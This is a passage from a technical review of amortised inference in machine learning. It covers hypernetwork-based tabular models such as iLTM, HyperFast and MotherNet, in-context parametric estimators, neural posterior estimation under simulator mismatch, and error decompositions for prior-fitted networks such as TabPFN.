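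The 46% probably overstates the advantage over ordinary neural networks, though. Three of the five tables also appear in iLTM's main regression benchmark, which includes a tuned multilayer perceptron trained from random weights. iLTM's error was 3% lower than the perceptron's on one table, 11% lower on another and 5% higher on the third, so the random-start network in the 46% comparison must have been unusually weak. Across all 18 tables in the benchmark, iLTM had the best average rank at 2.7, followed by TabPFN v2 at 2.9 and CatBoost at 3.0.

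### The settings that come back

MotherNet's users have nothing to tune. iLTM's published search space has 16 settings, not far short of the 19 that Kadra and colleagues tuned for an ordinary network. They include:

- the learning rate, anywhere from 0.000001 to 0.01, and the maximum number of fine-tuning steps
- dropout, either off or at 15%
- whether to use retrieval, its weight $\alpha$ and its temperature $\tau$
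- the number of networks to average, from 1 to 20
- the type of input, and the number and learning rate of the trees

The procedure also uses early stopping, so the user has to set aside validation rows. On small tables, validation scores are noisy, which again makes it hard to choose among many settings, as it does with ordinary networks.

On the TabZilla Hard benchmark, Bonet and colleagues tried iLTM's default settings and 29 random configurations on each table, with a 10-hour limit. The competing methods had the same allowance, so this benchmark cannot support Bonet and colleagues' claim that iLTM requires less tuning for each task. iLTM's mean AUC of 0.914 was slightly above the 0.911 for XGBoost and 0.907 for TabPFN v2, which could use at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. iLTM also had the best average rank, but the differences among the top five methods were not statistically significant.

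According to its Hugging Face page, *iLTM* "performs best when you tune its hyperparameters". On its PyPI page, updated in November 2026, the developers recommend a fixed list of 25 configurations. This list spares the user part of the search, but the user still has to compare the results on validation rows.

### Why training helps here and did not help MotherNet

The best evidence comes from Müller and colleagues, who fine-tuned both generators on their 30 small tables. After an hour of tuning, HyperFast scored 0.729 and a single MotherNet child scored 0.708. Two networks trained from random weights had similar scores, with a multilayer perceptron at 0.744 and a ResNet at 0.710. Gradient descent seems to have brought both generators to about the level of a conventional network, greatly improving HyperFast's poor starting weights and slightly worsening MotherNet's good ones.

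The number of rows may be one reason for the difference. For example, connect-4, one of iLTM's five comparison tables, has about 67,500 rows, but the generator can use at most 2,048 of them in a single pass. Fine-tuning can use the whole training set.

In the regression example, the ideal weight generated from 4 rows had an expected squared error of 0.50, and training it to fit those rows completely raised the error to 1.00. If gradient descent fits 40 rows instead, the error falls to 0.10 without regularisation, and the best possible penalty would reduce it only to 0.09.

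However, table size cannot explain the results on the 30 small tables. Each had at most 1,000 training rows, so HyperFast's generator could have used every row in a single pass, yet its weights were still poor and fine-tuning still helped. Size probably adds to the benefit of fine-tuning on large tables, but something else must explain the difference between HyperFast and MotherNet.

Averaging without attention is a plausible cause. Conditional neural processes, which average in a similar way, often underfit their context. If HyperFast's generated weights also underfit, gradient descent can recover useful signal in the training rows that the child network missed. HyperFast's poor results on tables from its own meta-training set fit this explanation.

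Bonet and colleagues tried attention in HyperFast's generator and found that it made training less stable and generalisation worse. The meta-training data might explain this, since 83 tables may be too few for a more flexible generator. MotherNet, by contrast, had a new synthetic table for every training example.

The source of the tables is another possible explanation, because synthetic tables differ from real ones in kind as well as in number. Retraining HyperFast on 1,806 tables does not settle this, because both the original and the retraining collections contained real tables. The published scores also come after a search that could include fine-tuning, so they do not measure how much the generated weights improved.

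Fine-tuning also changes different parts of the two systems. In the original HyperFast experiments, it adjusted the random features and principal components along with the generated layers. The generator does not set the random features or principal components, so fine-tuning could improve them even if the generator were ideal.

Table size therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but the evidence does not separate the effects of attention, the number of tables and the use of synthetic data, because HyperFast and MotherNet differ in all three. A direct test would train each type of generator on both synthetic and real tables and score the child networks before any fine-tuning. Neither team reports this experiment.

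## Amortised parameter estimators on data from another source

MotherNet, HyperFast and iLTM combine amortisation with a loss on held-out rows, so their results cannot isolate the effect of amortisation. Mittal, Bengio and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *In-Context Parametric Inference* by training transformers to output the parameters of linear models and small neural networks, and scoring those parameters on the same rows the transformer had read.

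### Scored on the rows it read

The maximum-likelihood version looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. With Gaussian noise, that means least squares. The MAP version (maximum a posteriori) adds the log of the parameters' prior probability. Here are both objectives, with held-out meta-training for comparison:

$$\text{Maximum likelihood:}\quad \max_\varphi\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p\big(y \mid x, g_\varphi(D)\big)$$

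$$\text{MAP:}\quad \max_\varphi\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log p\big(g_\varphi(D)\big) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p\big(y \mid x, g_\varphi(D)\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{Held-out:}\quad \max_\varphi\ \mathbb{E}_{(D,Q)}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q}\log p\big(y \mid x, g_\varphi(D)\big)$$

In the one-input regression example with four rows, an ideal maximum-likelihood generator outputs the least-squares weight, which has an expected squared error of 1.0. An ideal MAP generator outputs the ridge weight because its prior term acts as weight decay, and this reduces the expected squared error to 0.5.

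For linear regression, the MAP weights are also the posterior mean, so MAP and held-out training have the same ideal solution. But MAP requires the developer to specify the prior and the noise level, while an estimator trained on the held-out loss learns both from the datasets. For neural networks, the ideal solutions also differ, since the most probable weights need not give the best predictions.

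### Amortised and direct fitting compared

Mittal and colleagues tested their estimators on 88 tasks. For 36 of these, the number of inputs was fixed and each task had its own estimator. The other 52 shared 18 estimators, each of which handled problems of several sizes. With six random seeds each, this made 324 trained models for every kind of estimator. The datasets had 64 to 128 rows, and their true weights came from a standard Gaussian, which was also the prior in the MAP objective.

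The hardest of the fixed-size tasks used networks with two hidden layers. The comparison method, direct optimisation, maximised the likelihood separately on each dataset. The regression figures are squared errors on new rows, and the classification figures are accuracies with five classes:

| Task | Direct optimisation | Amortised maximum likelihood | Amortised MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, tanh, 1 input | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
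| Regression, tanh, 25 inputs | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Regression, ReLU, 1 input | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Regression, ReLU, 25 inputs | 1,703 | 1,899 | 1,919 |
| Classification, tanh, 2 inputs | 88.5% | 89.0% | 86.0% |
| Classification, tanh, 25 inputs | 40.9% | 40.2% | 20.0% |
| Classification, ReLU, 2 inputs | 93.8% | 93.9% | 93.1% |
| Classification, ReLU, 25 inputs | 62.0% | 60.8% | 61.7% |

One forward pass of the maximum-likelihood estimator came within about a point of direct optimisation on all four classification tasks. In regression it did better than direct optimisation with tanh units and worse with ReLU units. But direct optimisation had no prior penalty, so we can't tell from the table how amortised weights compare with carefully regularised ones.

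Amortised maximum likelihood sometimes outperforms direct optimisation, which is surprising because direct optimisation pursues the same objective on each dataset separately. A likely reason is that the transformer cannot reproduce the overfitted weights exactly and outputs something smoother. Akyürek and colleagues saw a similar effect when their small transformers behaved like ridge regression on noiseless data. Such smoothing is accidental regularisation whose strength nobody chose.

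The prior term does not always have its intended effect either. In linear regression with 100 inputs, amortised maximum likelihood and amortised MAP both had an error of 28.1, compared with 25.1 for direct optimisation. Predictions from the exact posterior had an error of 14.5, which a perfect MAP estimator would have matched. About half of the amortised MAP estimator's error therefore came from amortisation, and this outweighed any benefit from the prior term.

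On the 25-input tanh classification task, the MAP estimator's accuracy was 20.0%, which is chance for five classes. The multi-size estimator for five-class tanh networks was also near chance, with 20.3% accuracy on 2 inputs and 20.1% on 50. Maximum likelihood reached 85.6% on 2 inputs and 36.6% on 50.

The cause may be a local minimum at zero weights. Leaving biases aside, the class scores of a network with two hidden layers depend on the product of three weight matrices. If all the weights are about $\varepsilon$ in size, the scores are of order $\varepsilon^3$, but the penalty is of order $\varepsilon^2$. A small step away from zero therefore raises the penalty more than it improves the fit, so once a generator starts to output tiny weights, training does not push it towards larger ones. ReLU networks have the same local minimum, but their training evidently avoided it.

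The prior was correct, because the true weights came from it. Langevin sampling, a slow method that draws many sets of weights from the posterior of a single dataset, used the same prior and reached 41.2%. A Gaussian prior has its highest density at zero, but in high dimensions almost none of its draws lie near zero, so finding the point of highest density can give poor weights even when sampling does not.

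### One set of weights or a distribution

Mittal and colleagues also trained transformers to output distributions over weights, because averaging predictions over the whole posterior should in theory beat any single set of weights. They used Gaussians, normalising flows (which bend a simple distribution into a complicated one) and diffusion models. The point estimators did best on more tasks than these did, with the wins split about evenly between maximum likelihood and MAP.

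They favour the explanation that many settings of a network's weights give the same function, a problem that MotherNet's loss avoids. For example, a network with one hidden unit, $f(x) = v\tanh(wx)$, makes identical predictions with weights $w=1, v=2$ and $w=-1, v=-2$, so the posterior has two equal peaks. A point estimator only has to output one of them. A Gaussian trained to cover both is centred at zero, and if it treats $w$ and $v$ as independent, they have opposite signs in half of its draws, which turns the curve upside down.

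Larger networks have far more of these duplicates, because their hidden units can also be swapped. On the one-input tanh regression task, the Gaussian trained to cover the posterior had an error of 28.1, no better than random weights. A Gaussian trained by a different rule that favours fitting a single peak had an error of 0.6.

Linear regression has no such duplicates. With 100 inputs, four of the nine distribution estimators beat the point estimators' error of 28.1, and the best, a diffusion model, had an error of 22.9. Averaging also helped neural networks when the samples were good. On the 25-input tanh regression task, combining several runs of Langevin sampling reduced the error to 15.8, compared with 20.8 for amortised MAP. The point estimators won because the amortised distributions approximated the posterior poorly, not because averaging over the posterior is a bad idea.

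### Training on the wrong source

Mittal and colleagues then trained each one-input regression estimator on data simulated from the model it assumed, and tested it on data from a different source that did not fit that model. In a second version, they kept the form of the child network but trained the estimator on datasets from the test source.

| Test data | Child network | Estimator | Trained on assumed model | Trained on test source |
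|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tanh network | Linear | Maximum likelihood | 1.525 | 1.227 |
| Small tanh network | Linear | MAP | 1.541 | 1.225 |
| Linear | Small tanh network | Maximum likelihood | 0.399 | 0.382 |
| Linear | Small tanh network | MAP | 0.267 | 0.263 |
| Gaussian process | Small tanh network | Maximum likelihood | 0.027 | 0.002 |
| Gaussian process | Small tanh network | MAP | 0.025 | 0.014 |

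With a linear child on curved data, training on the right source brought both estimators to about 1.23. Several of the distribution estimators also ended near 1.22, so this is probably about the best a straight line can do. The extra 0.3 came from meta-training on the wrong datasets. An ordinary least-squares fit should avoid nearly all of it, since a line has only two parameters and every dataset has at least 64 rows.

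Overfitting is easiest to see on the linear data, where the noise has variance 0.25 and no predictor can have an expected error below that. Maximum likelihood exceeded this minimum by 0.149 and MAP by only 0.017. Training on the right source reduced maximum likelihood's excess only to 0.132, so most of that excess seems to come from fitting noise. Amortisation did not prevent this, but MAP's penalty did, as it would in per-dataset training.

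On the Gaussian-process data, MAP had seven times the error of maximum likelihood even after training on that source, presumably because the prior in its penalty still described random networks with standard Gaussian weights. An estimator trained on a held-out loss would have learned a new prior from the new datasets, but training doesn't change a penalty written into the objective.

In a harder test, Mittal and colleagues applied their multi-size estimators, trained only on simulated data, to 9 regression and 13 two-class tables from OpenML, all real data with at most 2,000 rows. With a neural network as the child, maximum likelihood classified 79.1% of new rows correctly and MAP 78.8%. With a linear child, the figures were 76.2% and 79.8%, respectively.

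The only baseline is random weights, which scored about 50%. The comparison includes no directly optimised network, tree-based model or TabPFN. Several of the datasets are imbalanced, and by OpenML's class counts, always predicting the more common class would average about 75% accuracy. These results show that some information carries over from simulated to real data, but not that the generated weights are good.

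### Refining the weights over several batches

The transformers in that study read the whole dataset at once, which becomes expensive for large datasets. *Iterative Amortized Inference*, the October 2025 paper behind the first section's taxonomy, proposes reading it in batches of up to 100 rows. Training also returns to a held-out loss. The generator starts from learned weights $\theta^{(0)}$ and applies the same transformer $h_\varphi$ repeatedly:

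$$\theta^{(t+1)} = h_\varphi\big(\theta^{(t)}, B_t\big)$$

Here $B_t$ is a fresh batch of context rows. The transformer can also receive the gradient of the loss on that batch. After each step, meta-training scores the new weights on held-out rows and adjusts $\varphi$ to improve that step alone, an approach Mittal and colleagues call greedy.

The procedure looks like gradient descent, but each step is meant to lower the held-out loss, so in principle more steps need not lead to overfitting.

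For linear regression with 100 inputs, the error fell from 16.3 after one step to 0.5 after five and 0.3 after ten. Much of this gain comes from extra data, because 100 rows barely determine 100 weights and ten batches contain up to 1,000 rows. Least squares on 1,000 rows would have an error of about 0.07, so some amortisation error remained. Batching saves computation, because attention needs 100,000 comparisons for ten batches of 100 rows but a million for one pass over 1,000 rows.

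Mittal and colleagues also report an error of 112 after 100 steps of Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, and about 16 after a single amortised step, which took an eighth of the time. Predicting zero for every query would give an error of about 100, so Adam had clearly not converged, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well gradient descent can do.

The same idea works for models that predict directly. These carry a provisional prediction for each query from batch to batch instead of a set of weights. Their error rates on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing show how refinement interacts with the source of the training tasks:

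| Test tasks | Training tasks | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 24.9% | 12.4% | 9.7% |
| Digits | Clothing | 29.1% | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Clothing | Clothing | 22.8% | 18.8% | 17.8% |
| Clothing | Digits | 31.9% | 26.1% | 24.2% |

More steps reduced every error rate, but training on the wrong source still led to higher error. The extra error on digits from training on clothing grew from 4.2 points to 6.0, while the extra error on clothing from training on digits shrank from 9.1 points to 6.4.

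Training the generator on the matching source did not always give better weights. After ten steps on the data alone, the generator trained on clothing had an error of 29.1% on digits, while the one trained on digits had 36.6%. This may be because clothing provides more varied tasks.

Refinement can also make predictions worse on unfamiliar data. In a test of inferring the causal order of 20 variables with nonlinear relationships from outside the training range, the error fell from 0.51 to 0.33 after five steps, then rose to 0.61 after ten. On ImageNet photographs, more than 90% of predictions were wrong at any number of steps when the weights were generated from the data alone. Using gradients reduced the error slightly, but it stayed above 83%.

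### Simulators that do not match the world

Scientists often want to estimate parameters rather than make predictions. A psychologist might have a program that simulates reaction times from a person's caution and speed of processing, and want to infer both from real reaction times. Neural posterior estimation amortises this inference. The developer draws parameters $\theta$ from a prior, runs the simulator to produce data $x$, and trains a network $q(\theta \mid x)$ to give high probability density to the parameters that produced each dataset.

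The network never takes the true parameters as input, so the loss rewards generalisation, and the exact posterior minimises it, by the same argument as for TabPFN. This result holds only for data like those the simulator produces. The network has received no training signal on other data, and its output there can look like an ordinary posterior but be wrong.

The simulator may describe the world poorly, in which case even exact Bayesian inference gives misleading parameters. The network may also depart from the exact posterior under that simulator, and only this second error comes from amortisation. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) isolated it in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* by comparing the network with Stan, which samples from each dataset's posterior separately. The two agreed closely on simulated reaction times, but disagreed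 considerably when the researchers replaced 10% of the times with contaminated ones, such as the slow responses of people whose minds had wandered.

An amortised estimator can be trained in a way that lets users detect when real data differ from the simulated training data. The estimator's summary network compresses each dataset into a short vector, and an extra term in the training loss pushes the vectors of simulated datasets towards a standard Gaussian distribution. Given real data, the user measures how far their summary vectors lie from those of simulated data and compares that distance with what chance alone would produce. Training requires no real data. In a model of a COVID-19 outbreak, five real datasets were enough to detect a mismatch almost every time.

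A longer summary can help the alarm detect unfamiliar data but make the estimates worse. In one test, the network estimated the two coordinates of a Gaussian's centre from 100 points. The exact posterior depends only on the average of the points, so a two-number summary is enough. With that summary, the alarm missed data that were more spread out than the simulator assumed, but the estimates were barely affected because the average was still informative. With four numbers, the alarm detected these data, but the estimates got worse because the extra numbers carried the unfamiliar spread into the rest of the network.

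### Training on real data without labels

An alarm does not correct the posterior. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, propose a correction based on a rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

$$p(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\theta \mid x)}$$

The left side does not contain $\theta$, so the right side must have the same value for every $\theta$. If the network's $q(\theta \mid x)$ replaces the exact posterior and is wrong, the ratio varies. The self-consistency loss is the variance of its logarithm over parameters drawn from $q$:

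$$\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big[\log p(x \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta) - \log q(\theta \mid x)\big]$$

Computing this requires no true parameters, so developers can train on real observations along with simulated ones.

A one-dimensional case shows the loss at work. Let $\theta$ have a standard Gaussian prior, let $x$ be $\theta$ plus noise of variance 1, and suppose the observation is $x = 4$. The exact posterior is Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1/2. If the network outputs exactly this, the terms in the brackets add up to a constant and the loss is zero. If it outputs a mean of 3 with the right variance, the brackets contain

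$$-(\theta-2)^2 + (\theta-3)^2 = 5 - 2\theta$$

plus a constant. The variance of this is $4 \times \tfrac12 = 2$, so gradient descent can detect the error and reduce it without knowing the true $\theta$.

Mishra and colleagues ran the same problem in ten dimensions. They trained the networks on 1,024 simulated datasets and, for the version with the self-consistency loss, 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3 in every dimension. They then tested the networks on observations centred further and further from zero. Once the centre reached 2, the ordinary estimator's posterior collapsed to almost zero variance around a wrong answer. With the self-consistency loss, the estimates stayed close to the exact posterior even well beyond 3. Even four unlabelled observations gave a clear improvement. In 100 dimensions, the match to the exact posterior was worse.

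On real data, they modelled yearly changes in air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States, with Stan as the reference. For the parameter that links each year's change to the previous one, the average distance between the network's posterior and Stan's was 0.161 without the extra loss. It fell to 0.070 after training on data from 4 of the countries, 0.054 with 8 and 0.009 with all 15. Much of the accuracy came from optimising the network on the test datasets by gradient descent, which gives up some of the amortisation. With all 15 countries, the network had been optimised on every test dataset, so the 0.009 does not measure accuracy on new ones.

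Mishra and colleagues stress that the self-consistency loss is not a regulariser. A regulariser changes the answer that training aims for, while this loss is minimised only by the exact posterior. For the same reason, it cannot correct errors in the simulator. If the reaction-time model does not account for mind wandering, a self-consistent network will reproduce the misleading posterior that Stan computes from that model.

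The method also needs a formula for the likelihood $p(x \mid \theta)$, which many simulators lack. A second network can estimate the likelihood, but then the two networks' errors can cancel out. For example, the loss is also zero if one network always returns the prior and the other gives the data the same probability under every $\theta$. The ordinary simulation loss has to rule out such solutions, and in the Gaussian experiments, estimating the likelihood gave less accurate results than using the known one.

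### Regularisation returns with the updates

If new kinds of data keep arriving, developers may want to repeat this training for each one. Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026), in *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, found that doing so naively can cause catastrophic forgetting, where the network improves on the latest data and loses its accuracy on earlier data. One remedy is to keep a few old observations and mix them into each update. Another adds a penalty to the loss:

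$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_j W^{(i)}_{j}\big(\varphi_j - \varphi^{(i)}_{j}\big)^2$$

Here $\varphi^{(i)}$ are the network's weights after the $i$-th earlier data source, and $W^{(i)}_j$ measures the importance of weight $j$ for that source. This is weight decay towards old solutions instead of towards zero, and the user has to choose $\lambda$. Both remedies reduced forgetting and gave posteriors closer to those from sampling than simulation-based training alone did.

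Another response to a simulator that may be wrong is to give the data less weight. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes a network that takes a number $\beta$ along with the data and outputs the posterior obtained by raising the likelihood to the power $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ this is the usual posterior, and as $\beta$ approaches zero it approaches the prior.

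In the one-input regression example, $\beta$ changes the ridge penalty from $\lambda$ to $\lambda/\beta$. With $\lambda = 4$ and $S = 4$, setting $\beta = 1/2$ doubles the penalty to 8, and the generator outputs a third of the least-squares weight instead of half. Users can therefore adjust the regularisation strength again without retraining. But values of $\beta$ between 0 and 1 can only strengthen the regularisation, so they would not help with the large-weight tasks, where the generator already shrinks the weights too much.

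A developer can also start from a network with a much broader prior than any one simulator. In *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation*, Pickens, Gohel and Satya (2026) gave TabPFN tables of simulated data, using each simulator parameter in turn as the label. They kept TabPFN's weights fixed and trained only a normalising flow on its internal encodings, with early stopping on 2,000 validation simulations.

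The encodings often captured the likely range of each parameter, but were worse at capturing how parameters depend on one another. For example, if the data show only that two parameters add up to about 3, each could be anything from 0 to 3, but they can't both be 0. Labels that contain one parameter at a time do little to make TabPFN encode that constraint. Pickens and colleagues compared three methods on 17 test problems. The most accurate on 11 of them was an earlier method that uses TabPFN to sample the parameters in sequence, each conditioned on those already drawn.

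## Prior-fitted networks outside their training distribution

A prior-fitted network (PFN) such as TabPFN can do badly on a real table for three reasons. The table may have too few rows to determine the answer, the network may approximate Bayesian inference poorly, or the synthetic tables used in meta-training may not resemble the real one. Hülskamp and colleagues derive a formula that separates these causes.

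### The parts of the error

Call the distribution of training tasks $\Pi$ and the distribution of users' tasks $\Pi'$. A task here is a relationship between inputs and labels, together with a number of context rows. Let $\lambda$ be the share of users' tasks that the prior can generate, even if rarely. The standard of comparison is an oracle that knows the true label probabilities for every task. On average, a network's log loss exceeds the oracle's by

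$$\mathcal{P} + \lambda\,(\mathcal{A} + \mathcal{C} + \Gamma) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{O}$$

| Term | What it measures | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Context error $\mathcal{C}$ | The loss of exact Bayesian inference because a finite table leaves the task uncertain | More rows |
| Amortisation error $\mathcal{A}$ | The gap between the network and exact inference on tasks from the prior | More or better meta-training, a larger network |
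| Coverage $\mathcal{P}$ | The distance from each real task to the closest task in the prior | A wider prior |
| Transport $\Gamma$ | The change in loss because real tasks come in different proportions from synthetic ones | A prior with more realistic proportions |
| Off-support $\mathcal{O}$ | The network's loss on tasks outside the prior, relative to the closest task inside it | A wider prior, or an architecture that extrapolates well |

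The last three terms together make up the mismatch between prior and real tasks. More pretraining on the same prior optimises only the amortisation error. The transport and off-support terms also depend on the network's weights, but pretraining does not optimise them because its loss includes no real tasks.

The transport term is the network's average excess loss on users' tasks minus its average under the prior. Suppose 90% of synthetic tasks are easy, with an excess loss of 0.02, and 10% are hard, with 0.20. The average under the prior is 0.038. If half of the users' tasks are hard, their average is 0.11, so the transport term is 0.072. If all their tasks are easy, the term is −0.018. Wrong proportions in the prior increase users' average loss only when the prior under-represents the tasks on which the network does badly.

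The off-support term can also be negative. The regression transformers that Goddard and colleagues trained on wide caps predicted well for weight vectors that their prior excluded. A network trained on tables of up to 1,000 rows is also outside its support when given 5,000 rows, even if its prior covers the relationship in the table. Nobody has yet measured the three mismatch terms for a PFN. Hülskamp and colleagues, who concentrate on the amortisation error, list this as an open problem.

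### How close a network comes to exact inference

Nobody can compute the exact posterior predictive distribution for the priors behind current models, because the synthetic causal graphs contain hidden variables and functions with jumps, which leave the likelihood without a usable formula. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore built a simpler prior that takes realistic input columns from TabICL's generator but produces binary labels with a small random neural network. They trained versions of TabICLv2 from scratch on this prior and compared them with Langevin sampling, using 24 chains of 60,000 steps for each test table.

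The sampler had lower log loss, but the gap was small for contexts of 4 to 4,096 rows. It was most visible at table sizes that were rare in training.

The remaining error was concentrated in a few query rows, mostly near the boundary between the classes. The worst tenth of the queries accounted for 60–66% of the error with 64 context rows, and for over 80% with 1,024 or more. At 4,096 rows, the network's prediction lay outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of the queries. The network also pulled confident predictions towards 50%, which is stronger regularisation than exact inference under the same prior would produce. A check of average calibration would have missed the problem, because the network's probabilities matched the observed frequencies well overall.

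In another test, Hülskamp and colleagues multiplied the inputs by 1.5, 2 or 3 and labelled them with the same kind of random network. The prior over labelling networks was still correct, so exact inference needed no adjustment. But the gap between the PFN and the sampler grew with the scale for every context of at least 64 rows. Garg and colleagues saw the same weakness when they tripled the inputs to their regression transformer. The sampler fits each dataset separately, so it has no training range that inputs could fall outside, although it also had the advantage of being given the right model.

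### What more pretraining does not remove

Part of the amortisation error, called the estimation error, comes from training on a limited number $M$ of synthetic datasets and should fall in proportion to $1/M$. In small versions of TabICLv2 and nanoTabPFN, a lightweight copy of TabPFN made for teaching, the estimation error fell as $M^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0.86 and 1.14, so ten times as many datasets left roughly a tenth of it.

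Independently trained networks still disagreed, however. Hülskamp and colleagues trained four networks that differed only in their random seeds and synthetic data, and counted how often two of them chose different classes for the same row of a real table. The rate fell quickly up to about 10,000 training datasets and then levelled off. For TabICLv2 it started at 9.1% and ended at 7.6%, while nanoTabPFN's rate dropped from 6.7% to 3.7%. Increasing TabICLv2 from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters lowered its rate from 7.5% to 5.9%.

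Averaging the networks removes the part of the error on which they differ. For $K$ networks $q_1, \dots, q_K$ with average prediction $\bar q$,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\mathcal{A}(q_k) = \mathcal{A}(\bar q) + \text{gain from averaging}$$

On real tables with up to 1,000 context rows, which is within the pretraining range, averaging improved the log predictive density (the average log probability of the true label) by 1.7–3.1%. The gain was smaller for eight full-size networks, at about 0.8% on a large benchmark after each of three training stages. Longer training improved every network but did not make their predictions more similar. A single PFN's predictions therefore depend slightly on the random seed its developers used.

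The other term, $\mathcal{A}(\bar q)$, is the error that all the networks share, so comparing them cannot reveal it. For example, eight networks that all fail to learn parity can make identical wrong predictions.

Hülskamp and colleagues think the rows with the largest disagreement are plausibly rare under the prior. As with parity, such cases add almost nothing to the average training loss. If one kind makes up 1 in 10,000 training queries and the network's loss there is 1.0 above the optimum, correcting the error completely would lower the average loss by 0.0001. An improvement of 0.001 on all the other queries would lower it by about ten times as much, so gradient descent tends to devote little of the network's capacity to the rare kind. Drawing more tables from the same prior does not change these proportions.

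Per-dataset training does not have this problem in the same form, because gradient descent fits the model only to the user's table. If the table follows a rare rule, every row in the loss follows that rule.

### How synthetic tables differ from real ones

Davies, de Menezes e Silva Filho and Ajmeri (2026), in *Mind the Gap?*, compared tables from TabICL's prior with two collections of real tables, one gathered from the web and one of 384 Kaggle datasets. They chose TabICL because its generator and default settings are public, while TabPFN's prior settings are not. They used 70 numbers to summarise each table's columns and the relations between them.

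A classifier could tell synthetic tables from web tables almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9997. For two random halves of the same collection, the AUC was 0.50, the level expected by chance. Histograms of column values were the most informative features, but the number of columns and the skewness of their values were also highly informative.

A classifier can separate two sets of tables almost perfectly using one unimportant difference, so Davies and colleagues also measured coverage. They counted a real table as covered if its average distance to the five nearest synthetic tables was no larger than is normal among synthetic tables themselves. By this measure, the prior covered 8.8% of the web tables and 16.0% of the Kaggle ones, while the web tables covered 98.8% of the synthetic ones. The synthetic tables therefore occupy a small part of the space of real tables. Both measures are needed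 because a classifier separated the two real collections with an AUC of 0.91, even though each covered at least 83% of the other.

Changing the prior's settings did not close the gap. Davies and colleagues tried more than 86,000 combinations, and the AUC never fell below 0.95. When they retested the best combinations on larger samples, the AUC rose to nearly 1 again. A search that also targeted coverage raised coverage to only 22% of the web tables. The generator seems to be limited in the kinds of columns and functions it can produce, whatever its settings.

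Davies and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between a table's distance from TabICL's prior and TabICL's rank among classical models, although one would expect the model to do worse on distant tables. They tested 200 classification datasets from the TALENT benchmark collection, and the largest correlation was 0.145. Measuring distance in TabICL's own internal representation made no difference. The study had enough datasets to reliably detect correlations above about 0.2, so a weak effect remains possible.

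There are two untested conjectures about why prior-fitted networks can work on tables unlike their training data. In-context learning may tolerate this mismatch better than ordinary training does, because the context supplies information about the new table. Alternatively, the network may learn a general form of regularisation from the causal graphs and trees in the prior, which transfers regardless of what the columns look like.

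The error formula suggests a third explanation, because its coverage term compares only the probability of the label given the inputs. A table of skewed laboratory values may look nothing like a synthetic table, but it adds no coverage error if the prior can generate the rule that links those values to the diagnosis. It is hard to tell from summaries of columns and correlations whether it can. The failures were severe for parity and repeated jumps, where the rule itself was missing from the prior or very rare in it.

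Other researchers also treat resemblance between synthetic and real data as an incomplete guide to transfer. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) measures whether each benchmark task lies near some synthetic task, and describes structural similarity as only one possible explanation for transfer. However, *Shaping the Prior* (2026) reports better benchmark results with O'Prior, a prior that makes the dependencies between columns more like those in real tables. O'Prior changes several things at once, so the improvement may not come from the added resemblance.

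### Whether more rows rescue a wrong prior

In the ridge regression example, more data removed nearly all the harm from a wrong prior, because a Gaussian prior gives every possible weight some probability. For priors that exclude the truth, Nagler (2023) proves in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that, under certain conditions, the exact posterior predictive distribution converges to the task in the prior that is closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

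Suppose every synthetic task has a positive rate of either 20% or 60%, and the rate in a real population is 50%. The divergence from the true rate is 0.223 for 20% and 0.020 for 60%. Each row therefore adds 0.203 on average to the log odds in favour of 60%, and after 100 rows the odds are typically hundreds of millions to one. The prediction settles at 60%, while simple counting would approach 50%. The remaining divergence of 0.020 is the coverage error. More rows increase the probability the model assigns to the 60% rate without reducing this error.

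A trained PFN approximates exact inference only for the table sizes used in training. The first TabPFN was trained on tables of up to about 1,000 rows, but its predictions improved when it was given more rows. Nagler explains this by treating the network as an ordinary statistical method whose many settings were fixed during meta-training. The network's error on a new table splits into variance, which is how much the prediction depends on the particular rows sampled, and bias, which remains after averaging over all possible samples.

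A simpler method shows what can happen to bias and variance. It predicts a label by averaging the labels of all context rows within a distance $\theta$ of the query. A wide window averages out noise but blurs real structure, so $\theta$ sets the strength of regularisation. Meta-training would choose the best $\theta$ for the synthetic tables. As the number of rows $n$ grows, the window should narrow in proportion to $n^{-1/(4+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With one input, going from 1,000 to 100,000 rows calls for a window about 2.5 times narrower. If $\theta$ stays fixed as rows are added, the variance continues to fall but the bias does not change.

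Softmax attention has a similar limitation. If all the attention scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the weight of every context row lies between $e^{-2B}/n$ and $e^{2B}/n$. No single row matters much in a large table because of the upper bound, so the variance vanishes as the table grows. Nagler proves that the variance vanishes for a one-layer transformer with any fixed weights. However, distant rows never lose their influence, because of the lower bound. If half the rows are far from the query, they keep at least $\tfrac12 e^{-2B}$ of the total attention however large the table becomes.

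The bias can vanish over a wide range of tasks only if, as the table grows, the prediction comes to depend solely on rows close to the query, which attention of this kind cannot guarantee. Several attention heads combined may still keep the bias small, but meta-training optimises them for this only at the table sizes it uses.

Nagler tested the first TabPFN on 500 simulated datasets with five inputs and a label probability that followed a sine wave. As predicted, its variance fell in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rows. Its squared bias fell until about 1,000 rows, the limit of TabPFN's training range, and then stayed roughly constant.

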